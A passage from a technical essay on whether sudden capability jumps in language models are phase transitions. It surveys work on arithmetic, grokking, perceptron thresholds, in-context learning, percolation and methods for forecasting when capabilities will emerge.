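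As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A graph with one run at each size can therefore show a jump because one run happened to fail and the next happened to succeed. A physicist might also expect runs to split into separate groups of successes and failures near a first-order transition, where a sample can be in either phase. However, success first became possible at three layers, or at two attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) per layer. These are the minimum sizes at which a small network can do the task, and they are not evidence about the limit of ever larger systems.

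Partial credit also has a weakness, which is that it can ignore how far an answer is from the correct one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they earn the same credit, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Similarly, Berti and colleagues note that a model answering 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

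Token edit distance is a poor measure of skill at arithmetic, though it can still show whether a model's outputs changed gradually, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues needed it for. A model might get more digits right by estimating the rough size of an answer, without having learned to carry. Gradual improvement in digit accuracy therefore does not rule out a sudden change in the model's method.

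Wei also argues that people care about exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any amount of credit for 37 would be arbitrary. A smooth substitute metric would be very useful if it predicted when the exact score would rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Later methods, such as observational scaling laws, try to make that prediction. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who considers the abilities still unpredictable because the mirage paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

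In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to jumping over a hurdle. An athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A coach knows the hurdle's height in advance, but Barak argues that nobody may know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which tasks the model could do that one with a tenth of the compute could not.

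These replies argue that capability jumps matter, but they do not depend on premise 2. Wei accepts that performance might look smooth if researchers trained models at enough intermediate sizes, but holds that the jump would still matter because a forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would miss the rise.

### What changes inside a model that learns to add

In small models, learning to add involves abrupt internal changes. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models had about 10.6 million parameters. They learned the digits of the answer from left to right, the opposite of how people add, and the training loss dropped sharply as they learned each digit.

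The models also did not learn the digits independently. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random one, the models failed to learn the lower digits, and most error rates stayed near chance. So the accuracy of each digit in these models did not improve smoothly and independently, as the p^k illustration assumes. However, these changes happened during training at one model size, and the pattern across sizes may differ.

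*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) finds that small transformers compute whether each pair of digits produces a carry, then work out how carries pass along the row. Changing only the internal signal for the carry that determines a digit changed that digit of the answer and no others. The strength of this signal might be a better order parameter than the score because it tracks the mechanism directly.

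Large language models may not learn such a complete method. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that they anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. This works fairly well when adding two numbers but becomes much less reliable with more, because the carries are harder to predict. A jump in the score on two-number sums could therefore mean that a model has learned a shortcut rather than a general ability to add.

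Addition thus has a plausible structural change and, in small models, a plausible order parameter. Fixing the training recipe would give it a usable control parameter. But evidence of sharpening is missing. The GPT-3 scores come from a handful of model sizes, and the simplest theory of the curve predicts no sharpening.

### What a real test looks like

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a proper test of sharpening on modular addition, a simpler kind of arithmetic that works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 53 hours, 50 + 10 gives 7. Networks learning this task often memorise their training examples quickly and only much later begin to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking.

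Bi and colleagues kept the network's design fixed and used the number of hours on the clock as the system's size. The control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums in the training data. The order parameter measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated along its five main directions of variation. They trained 50 networks at each combination of clock size and training fraction, starting with 13 clock sizes between 53 and 251.

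The rise in the order parameter became narrower on larger clocks, near a common training fraction of about 0.39. Bi and colleagues then made two further checks that physicists use:

- They calculated the Binder cumulant, a statistic that depends on the spread of results between runs. Near a critical point, its curves for different system sizes should cross at about the same value of the control parameter, and here they did.
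- They measured how much the order parameter varied between runs. At a strict transition the peak in this variation should keep growing with the system's size, while at a smooth crossover it should level off. Continued growth fitted the data better.

A closer study with clocks of up to 397 hours strengthened both results and put the crossing at a training fraction of about 0.42. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also used clock size, rather than the number of neurons, as the system size. After rescaling, the accuracy curves from 350 training runs fell roughly onto a single curve.

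The evidence favours a phase transition in the strict sense but is not conclusive. The largest clock is less than eight times the size of the smallest, and Bi and colleagues compared continued growth with only one simple formula for levelling off. They also could not determine whether the transition was continuous or first-order.

Bi and colleagues' method would also be hard to apply to large language models, because it requires many versions of the same task at different sizes and dozens of runs of each. They reject parameter count as a measure of system size because changing it produces a different model, not a larger version of the same task. Anyone who treats language models of different sizes as larger and smaller samples of the same system would have to answer that objection.

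### Definitions that look beneath the score

Lubana and colleagues define emergence more narrowly than Wei and colleagues did in 2022. As data, compute or parameters increase, an emergent capability must meet three conditions:

1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability.
2. Several tasks show nonlinear improvement at the same time.
3. The model learns a structure underlying its training data that is instrumental to the capability, and progress on the capability follows the learning of that structure.

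Lubana and colleagues tested the definition with an artificial language that had its own grammar and rules about which words could go together. For example, a sentence could not describe a telephone as walking. Transformers suddenly began to improve on narrower tasks once they had learned the grammar and these rules. The researchers also modelled part of this process as percolation.

The p^k curve is nonlinear, so it can meet the first condition without any change of structure. The third condition excludes a pure scoring effect. But the definition doesn't require the change to sharpen as a system grows, so a capability could meet all three conditions and still follow a smooth curve. The definition also deliberately leaves "structure" informal.

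Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for what several suddenly improving tasks have in common, then designing a test for that shared structure. Progress on the test might show when a model in another training run would improve on all of those tasks. This could help forecasters whether or not the change is a strict phase transition.

Krakauer and colleagues require more evidence about the model's internals. In their view, emergence requires a new and much simpler description that predicts what the system does without tracking all its small parts. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its density, pressure and velocity without following each molecule. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a few internal variables that explain an ability without reference to the individual weights.

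They give five possible signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system gains components
- a rapid change at a critical value
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the ability to carry what it learned on one task over to different tasks

An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The description of water as a fluid is emergent, but it does not depend on a jump. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last missing piece and then suddenly work, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence.

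They also note that in many physical systems, simple and nearly identical parts create order by following the same rules, whereas a language model takes in structure from complex text, and training adjusts every parameter individually. This difference matters for extrapolation. Finite-size scaling works on percolation grids because the same rule fills every site, whatever the grid's size, but a small language model is not necessarily a small sample of a larger one in this sense.

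### How to forecast under each reading

If a jump comes from applying a threshold to a smooth curve, a forecaster doesn't need a critical point to predict it. Suppose the error rate per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, from 0.8 at 100 million parameters to 0.4 at 1 billion. The scores on ten-token answers are then almost zero and 0.6%, which give little sign of the later rise. But extending the trend in the error rate gives 0.1 at 100 billion parameters, and therefore a predicted score of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The forecast requires a regular trend in the error rate and a reliable way to convert it into the score. Correlated errors like those Hou and colleagues found would make this conversion inaccurate.

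When outcomes differ between random seeds, a forecaster should predict the probability of success instead of a single score. Estimating that probability takes several training runs at each model size, which is expensive for large models. In such cases, one small model's failure would be weak evidence that the next model, or even another of the same size, will fail too.

A strict transition is harder to foresee from a trend. On an infinite percolation grid, the share of sites in an infinite cluster is exactly zero at p = 0.40, 0.50 and 0.59. A curve fitted to those values would also predict zero at 0.60, but an infinite cluster exists there because 0.60 is above the critical point of 0.5927. First-order transitions can be just as hard to foresee. The density of liquid water falls by only about 4% between 20 °C and 100 °C, and extrapolating that trend would not predict the 1,600-fold drop when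 it boils.

Other measurements may give more warning, as finite-size scaling does in percolation, but only to someone who knows what to measure and how it should change with size. If a capability jump is a phase transition in the strict sense, it has a critical point that someone could locate, but naive extrapolation can be less reliable. Until researchers know enough about a capability to find that point, calling its arrival a phase transition gives forecasters a reason to distrust the trend line without giving them another way to predict the jump.

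## Learning systems whose critical point has been calculated

Researchers can calculate where a jump will happen in a few simplified learning systems: a single artificial neuron learning a hidden rule, a stripped-down transformer learning to pick up tasks from its prompt, and a small language model trained on an invented language. These systems test the theoretical half of premise 3, the claim that theory can locate the critical points of capability jumps.

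### A neuron that learns a hidden rule

A perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if negative. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1. Theorists study how it learns by imagining a "teacher" perceptron with randomly chosen, hidden weights. The teacher labels random examples, and a "student" of the same design has to work out the weights from the labelled examples.

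The control parameter is m/n, the number of examples per weight, and the system's size is n. The order parameter is the overlap between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if the student has learned nothing. In 1990 Géza Györgyi calculated that perfect generalisation, meaning no errors on new examples, becomes possible at about 1.25 examples per weight. Just below that point, even an ideal student would mislabel nearly one new example in five.

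Counting the possible weight settings shows why there is a threshold. A perceptron with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of remaining settings. So no method can reliably identify the teacher from fewer than 1,000 examples.

A better estimate comes from asking how long wrong students survive. About 10¹⁸² students differ from the teacher in exactly 150 of the 1,000 weights. Each of them agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability 0.747, so the expected number that still fit after m examples is:

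10¹⁸² × 0.747^m

After 1,000 examples, about 10⁵⁵ of these students remain. After 1,500, the expected number is far below one. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin counted all wrong students in this way and found that the expected number vanishes above 1.448 examples per weight. This improved on the first rigorous proof of the transition, in Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), which needed 2.08 examples per weight.

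Both numbers are too high because they rely on an average. A few unlucky sets of examples leave an enormous number of wrong students, which raises the average even when a typical set leaves none. Györgyi instead estimated the typical case with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that lacked a mathematical proof. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) supplied the proof in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* and put the threshold at 1.249.

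Their formula reduces a problem with any number of weights to a function of two numbers:

F(q, r) = ψ(r) + (m/n)·Ψ(q) − rq/2

Here q is the overlap with the teacher, and r measures the strength of the evidence about each weight. The function ψ describes guessing one weight from a noisy measurement, and Ψ describes predicting one label. The calculation minimizes F over r for each q, then maximizes the result over q. The maximizing q is the overlap an ideal student would reach in an infinitely large system. It is a partial overlap below 1.249 examples per weight and q = 1 above that threshold.

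The threshold is also the point at which the labels have supplied enough information to identify the teacher, which takes one bit per weight. The first labels supply a full bit each, but later ones supply less because the student can already predict many of them. The total reaches one bit per weight at 1.249 examples per weight, an average of about 0.8 bits per label.

### When learning is possible but out of reach

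The weights can be hard to find even when the examples contain enough information to determine them. A student with 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples could in principle test all 10³⁰¹ settings and keep the only one that fits, but no computer could finish the search. Barbier and colleagues therefore also analysed an efficient algorithm, generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), which starts with no information about the weights and repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and the uncertainty of that estimate.

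GAMP in effect climbs the curve of F from q = 0 and stops at the first peak. Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, the peak at q = 1 is the highest, but a lower peak at a partial overlap still stands in the way. The algorithm gets stuck there, much as superheated water stays liquid above its boiling point. At about 1.493 the lower peak disappears and GAMP finds the teacher. For 1,000 weights, the two thresholds give three ranges:

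| Number of examples | Students that fit every example | Result of GAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,249 | Very many | Partial overlap |
| About 1,249 to 1,493 | Only the teacher's weights | Partial overlap |
| Above about 1,493 | Only the teacher's weights | All weights correct |

The thresholds are exact only for infinitely many weights, so the boundaries would be somewhat blurred at this size. Still, a forecaster who had calculated the figure of 1,249 and then watched GAMP learn would see no jump until about 244 examples later. Other methods may need more examples. When Barbier and colleagues tried logistic regression, a standard statistical method, it did not generalise perfectly anywhere near GAMP's threshold.

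Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms must fail between the two thresholds, but Barbier and colleagues knew of none that succeeded and tended to think none exists. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a later textbook treatment, also reports that no known efficient algorithm beats GAMP in this range. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), at least four algorithms can solve the problem outside a window of about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. The paper also notes that the teacher's weights are isolated from other settings that fit the examples, so a search cannot approach them through successively closer solutions.

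Forecasts based on one algorithm's limits may not hold for another, as the history of these numbers shows. Györgyi's 1990 calculation included 1.493, but he did not connect it with what any algorithm could do. Other physicists argued that false solutions would persist until at least 1.628 examples per weight, and speculated that algorithms based on random sampling would fail below that point. GAMP, which works differently, succeeds with fewer examples.

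A forecaster who knows both thresholds can rule out a jump before 1.249 examples per weight with any learning algorithm. Its timing after that depends on the algorithm. A warning based on 1.249 may come too early, while one based on 1.493 would come too late if someone found a better algorithm.

In *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, GAMP runs with 10,000 weights closely follow the curve that theory predicts for an infinite system. But modest changes to the task move the thresholds. The table gives both thresholds for four tasks with binary weights, measured in examples per input, which for the basic perceptron is the same as examples per weight.

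| Task | Learning becomes possible | Efficient algorithm succeeds | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is the sign of the sum | 1.249 | 1.493 | 20% |
| Label shows whether the sum's size exceeds a cutoff | 1.00 | 1.566 | 57% |
| Three possible labels | 2.45 | 2.89 | 18% |
| Network with two hidden neurons | 1.54 | 1.99 | 29% |

*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) gives the values for three labels, and *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives those for two hidden neurons. On the cutoff task, Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers. It learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples than GAMP needed.

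Some changes remove the jump. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) found that discrete weights can produce a sudden jump to perfect generalisation. When the weights vary continuously and the training error depends on them smoothly, the error on new examples declines gradually, eventually in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Barbier and colleagues likewise found no transition in a perceptron whose nonzero weights came from a bell curve. Training adjusts a language model's weights in very small steps, so the jump in the binary perceptron is not direct evidence that language models have one.

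The calculation required a complete description of the problem. The theorists knew that the inputs were random and independent, that each weight was +1 or −1, and that the label was the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. GAMP also used the weights' possible values and the labeling rule. The labels contained no errors, a condition that perfect recovery typically requires.

### Learning tasks from a prompt

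In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. For instance, a language model that sees a few English phrases with their Italian translations may be able to translate the next one. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculates when a simplified transformer gains this ability for a mathematical task.

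Each prompt contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved one. An example's input x is a list of d numbers, and its answer is:

y = w · x + noise

The task vector w is a list of d hidden numbers, and w · x means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the results. The vector is fixed within a prompt but can change between prompts. To solve the last example, the model has to infer w from the earlier ones.

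Lu and colleagues varied the diversity of training tasks. All the training prompts use a fixed set of k task vectors, so a model could do well in training by memorising them. To detect this, they subtracted the model's error on training tasks from its error on new ones, and used this gap, g, as the order parameter. A large gap means the model relies on tasks it has memorised, while a gap of zero means it does as well on new tasks as on training tasks. The control parameter is κ = k/d, the number of training tasks per dimension, and the system's size is d.

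The model uses linear attention, which keeps the step that compares parts of the prompt with each other but leaves out a transformer's normalisation steps and fully connected layers. In essence, its prediction is:

prediction = x_new · Γ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the solved examples)

The average is a rough estimate of the task vector, and the matrix Γ, which has about d² trained entries, corrects this estimate.

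To find the transition, Lu and colleagues let d grow without limit. The number of tasks and the number of examples per prompt grew in proportion to d, because it takes about d examples to pin down d hidden numbers. The number of training prompts grew in proportion to d², to match the size of Γ. They then took a second limit, in which the prompts and the training set become very large even relative to those scales. If the answers contain no noise, the gap is:

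g = 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and g = 0 when κ is above 1

Noise makes the line steeper but leaves the critical point at κ = 1.

The value depends on how many directions the training tasks cover. Suppose d is 100 and the training set contains 60 tasks. Their vectors cover at most 60 independent directions, so training provides no information about the other 40. A new task vector has on average 40% of its squared length in those 40 directions. The model misses that part, so the gap is 0.4. With 80 tasks the gap is 0.2, and with 100 it is zero because the tasks cover every direction.

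The gap reaches zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly from −1 to 0. The transition is therefore continuous, like the loss of magnetisation in iron. The kink appears only in the second limit. With shorter prompts, the gap curves smoothly past κ = 1 even when d is infinite, and at high diversity it shrinks in proportion to 1/κ.

Simulations of the linear model with d between 100 and 140 matched the calculated curves. Lu and colleagues then trained more realistic nonlinear transformers with d equal to 20, 40 and 80. Plotted against k/d, the gap was consistent across the three sizes, as the theory predicts, but it approached zero at a k/d below 1. The theory correctly predicted how the number of tasks needed grows with d, but overestimated the number itself.

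The theory predicts that error on new prompts peaks when the number of training prompts is about d². In a separate test of four kinds of model, the number of prompts at the peak grew as d raised to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2.

Lu and colleagues also did their calculation to explain a threshold in task diversity that Raventós and colleagues had already found in experiments with transformers. Some steps of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous. The model they analyze trains on a fixed data set until it fits the data exactly, whereas large language models train mostly on fresh text.

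Later work relaxed the assumption that tasks vary equally in every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition remains when training tasks favour some directions, and that it does not depend on the test tasks. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, studied tasks that share a structure and found a sharp transition governed by that structure. By the geometric argument above, if every task of interest varied along only 10 of the 100 directions, as few as 10 training tasks could cover them. The forecaster therefore needs to know the number of independent ways tasks differ, which may be much smaller than the length of the input.

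### Linking facts in an invented language

In their study of emergence, Lubana and colleagues calculated a critical point for a system closer to a real language model, a model trained on an artificial language. The main version of the language has 900 entities, such as a person or a telephone, and 18,000 properties, such as being tall. Entities and properties are divided into ten classes, and every property is valid for every entity in its class. But the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of its valid properties. A model that has learned the classes should also accept valid pairs it has never seen.

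A language model could infer facts missing from its training text by linking facts that the text contains. Suppose the text says that a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks. Since men and lawyers share one property, the model might infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. Lubana and colleagues represented such facts as a graph, with entities on one side, properties on the other, and an edge for each pair that appears together in the text. As in percolation on a grid, one giant cluster forms above a threshold number of edges, and the model can then link facts across much of the graph.

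The threshold follows from a simple argument. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the probability that any given edge exists. Then:

1. Someone who follows an edge to a property finds about pE further edges there, each leading to another entity.
2. Each of those entities has about pK further edges, leading to new properties.
3. So each round trip multiplies the number of properties reached by p²EK.

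If p²EK is less than 1, the search dies out and the cluster is small. If it is greater than 1, the search can keep growing. The critical point is therefore:

p_c = 1/√(EK)

The graph has EK possible edges, so the expected number at the threshold is p_c × EK, or √(EK). For 1,000 entities, quadrupling the number of properties doubles it:

| | 4,000 properties | 16,000 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Possible edges | 4 million | 16 million |
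| Critical edge probability | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Edges at the threshold | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Average properties per entity | 2 | 4 |
| Average entities per property | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both cases, the last two rows multiply to 1, as they must for the argument to hold. Above the threshold, the giant cluster grows roughly in proportion to p − p_c, so the transition is continuous.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on a stream of fresh sentences and tracked how often the models paired entities with valid descriptive properties. The models learned the grammar within about 100 training steps and the rules for verbs after about 1,000. Descriptive accuracy stayed low until on the order of 10,000 steps, then began to climb. It reached 30–35%, whereas memorising the pairs seen by the start of the climb would have allowed at most 20%.

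If the number of edges grows in proportion to training steps, the climb should start at a step proportional to √K. The researchers varied K from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the climb by a factor of about 1.6. When they divided the number of steps by √K, the starting points approximately lined up. This was also true when they used 1,800 entities or only two classes.

The support is limited. The largest K is less than three times the smallest, which makes it hard to tell similar exponents apart. One measure, the average probability that the model gave to valid properties, fit any exponent from 0.5 to 1, although closer inspection favoured 0.5. Lubana and colleagues also did not directly measure the largest cluster inside the network, so they relied on scores that should rise with it.

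The theory did not extend to a related skill, unscrambling sentences. The step at which the models began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew as K^1.5, and with 1,800 entities the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain either exponent, though they suspect that the models were also learning other mechanisms the task requires. With an exponent of 1.5, the same range of K delays the transition by a factor of 4.2 instead of 1.6. A forecaster who applied the percolation result to unscrambling would therefore have expected the skill far too early in the languages with the most properties.

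Even for descriptive properties, the theory predicts how the transition shifts but not where it occurs. In the main version of the language, the threshold √(EK) is about 4,025 edges. Dividing the graph into ten classes gives the same total, because each class needs about 402 edges. Each training step uses 128 sentences, and roughly a quarter of them describe an entity's properties, so each step supplies about 32 pairs. At that rate, the graph would reach the threshold after about 126 steps, roughly 80 times earlier than the observed climb.

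One possible reason is that the model has to see a pair several times before learning it. If it needed to see each pair four times, and sentences sampled all the allowed pairs equally, about 4,025 pairs would have reached that number after roughly 7,300 steps, which is much closer to the observed transition. But the same assumption makes the predicted transition step grow roughly as K^0.85 instead of K^0.5, the scaling that the experiments support.

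The result is still useful to someone who has already observed one transition. If a model trained on a language with 18,000 properties starts its climb at step 10,000, the theory predicts that a model trained on a language with 36,000 will start at about step 14,100. This prediction requires a first measurement, so for a dangerous capability, some model would already need to have it.

### What would replace the known structure of the data

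In all three systems, the researchers had created the data themselves and knew its structure exactly. Nobody has a comparable description of web text, or of the parts of it that teach a model a particular skill. Finding software vulnerabilities shows what would be missing:

| System | What the theorists knew | Possible counterpart for finding vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | The form of the rule and the possible weights | A rule that determines which code is vulnerable |
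| Linear attention | The number of independent ways tasks can vary | The number of independent ways programs and their flaws can vary |
| Formal language | Every entity, property and valid pair | Every relevant programming concept and the links between them |

The formal language may be the most natural comparison, since finding a vulnerability often means connecting separate facts. One common flaw occurs when a program releases a block of memory and later uses it. To find it, a model might have to connect one function that releases the memory, another that still holds its address, and the order in which the two run. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a capability appears when a graph of learned regularities percolates. Someone would still have to specify the graph to calculate a critical point from this description.

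That would require choices with no obvious right answer. Writing past the end of an array could count as one concept or as fifty, depending on how finely the forecaster distinguishes cases, and each choice changes E or K. If the estimates of E and K could each be ten times too high or too low, the highest plausible value of √(EK) would be 100 times the lowest.

The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Lubana and colleagues give a more general formula for graphs in which some nodes have more possible links than others. When both sides of the graph have the same distribution of links, it reduces to:

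p_c = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k(k − 1)⟩

Here k is the number of possible links at a node, and the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. If every node has 10 possible links, the threshold is 10/90, so a giant cluster forms once about 11% of the links are present. If instead 90% of nodes have 5 possible links and 10% have 55, the average is still 10, but the threshold falls to 10/315, or about 3%, because the well-connected nodes join many clusters. Some concepts appear in programming text far more often than others, so a forecaster who assumed an even distribution could place the threshold much too high.

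The forecaster would also have to convert links into an amount of training. This conversion can be badly wrong even when every pair is known, as it was for the estimate of 126 steps in the formal language. For a large model, there is also the uncertainty about algorithms that the perceptron illustrates, since a better training method might learn the same skill from less data.

Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for the relevant structures in open models with saved training checkpoints, such as the Pythia family. They would start with capabilities that, like the one in their experiment, require a model to learn facts and combine them in new ways. Researchers would have to estimate these structures from what the models have learned, because no designer can supply them.

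## Forecasting a jump from models that do not yet show it

Without a theory that covers real training data, a forecaster can still measure smaller models and extend the trend. This works best once a jump is under way. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, but these were tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

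*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) posed the harder problem of predicting when models will first beat chance at a task, using only models that do not yet beat it. Solving it requires a measurement that changes while the ordinary score stays flat.

### Measuring very small success rates

A model that scores zero on a test of 100 questions can still have a small chance of answering some of them correctly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such small chances with a method called PassUntil, which samples a model's answers to the same question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

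To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of curve as Schaeffer and colleagues' illustration, in which the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

P(N) = e^(−cN^(−α))

The constants c and α depend on the task. Under this formula, −ln P shrinks as N grows, and every tenfold increase in N multiplies it by the same factor, which is 0.6 in the illustration below.

| Parameters | −ln P | Success rate |
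|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100 billion | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 trillion | 1.5 | 22% |

The two smallest models would usually score zero on 100 questions, but someone who measured their success rates precisely could calculate the other three rows.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were writing short programs, reasoning about dates and naming a film from a string of emoji. They fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest questions.

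| Task | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Dates | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji films | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The paper's headline result is a forecasting error of 0.05%, but the same method was off by 19% on the emoji task. Even the largest model succeeded less than 6% of the time, so these forecasts cover only the beginning of a jump. The method also needs tasks on which random guessing almost never works, because on questions with four options, lucky guesses would hide a success rate of 1 in 20,000.

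Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must follow an unusual pattern from its prompt. On five, growth sped up as the models got larger, and the researchers could fit a curve only afterwards. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit.

Hu and colleagues suggested that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain several circuits, internal mechanisms that can each solve the task, and a better one becomes dominant as models grow. Having many steps does not explain the acceleration, since Hu and colleagues proved that if each step's success rate follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step limits the overall success rate.

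A made-up example shows how this would affect a forecast. Suppose that at 100 million parameters, circuit A succeeds 0.01% of the time, and its −ln P falls by a tenth with each tenfold increase in size. Circuit B starts out thousands of times less successful, with a −ln P of 20, but this halves with each tenfold increase. At 1 billion parameters, A is still ahead, with a success rate of 0.025% against 0.005%. A forecast that extends the trend from these two sizes would give a success rate of about 0.12% at 100 billion parameters, but B would by then succeed about 8% of the time. The forecast would be too low by a factor of almost 70, even though −ln P changes smoothly with size for both circuits.

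### Reading probabilities directly

A language model gives some probability to every possible output, including ones it almost never produces. Researchers could therefore calculate the log-probability of, say, a deceptive reply in each of a series of models, and might see it rise long before any model wrote such a reply. This takes far less compute than drawing 100,000 samples.

But the same plan or program can be written in many ways, and the probability of one wording may be a poor guide to the total probability of all of them. Hu and colleagues rejected the shortcut for this reason. Larger models are also more coherent in general, which can make a harmful reply more probable along with every other sensible reply.

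In multiple-choice data from Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both rose slowly as models grew, then separated at a little over 10²² training operations. Someone who tracked only the log-probability of correct answers would have seen it rise, but that rise did not mean the models were getting better at choosing between the options. The gap between the two log-probabilities measures that ability, and it gave little warning.

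*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with a finished model and a sample of test queries, none of which is likely to trigger a particular harmful output. From the highest probabilities of that output in the sample, it estimates how many of the far more numerous queries after release would be likely to trigger it. The forecasts worked across the settings tested, whereas a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution badly underestimated the risk. However, the paper's method extrapolates from few queries to many on one model, and does not forecast how a larger model would behave.

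### Making the jump come early

Finetuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in a prompt. More finetuning data moves the starting point further towards weak models. They used this shift to predict where the jump would occur without finetuning:

1. Take checkpoints of a weak model that are all close to chance on the task.
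2. Finetune each checkpoint on subsets of the task data, often including subsets of only a few hundred examples.
3. Find the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise for each amount of data.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In practice they fitted two formulas together:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

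L is the model's pretraining loss, used as the measure of scale, and D is the number of finetuning examples. Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. The constants k, α and C describe how E changes with D.

The procedure resembles measuring water's boiling point at several pressures to predict it at another. But the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which links boiling point to pressure, comes from thermodynamics, whereas Snell and colleagues chose their second formula because it fitted well. A version of their formula without the logarithm generally gave worse predictions.

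They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Only checkpoints of the smallest model went into the fit, and the two larger models showed where the jumps really were. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. With all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the forecasts for all four tasks succeeded, many by a wide margin. Snell and colleagues then removed the more capable checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could reach:

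| Task | Compute at the jump, relative to the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are the longest distances over which the forecasts succeeded, and a shorter-range forecast on GSM8K narrowly failed. The tolerance is also wide for such short distances. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues equated a 0.15 drop in loss with growing a model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would mean very roughly a threefold error in model size.

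Snell and colleagues forecast a jump in performance on APPS, a difficult programming test. The Llama 2 models they used, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. Their method predicted that the jump would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because Llama 2 has no model that large.

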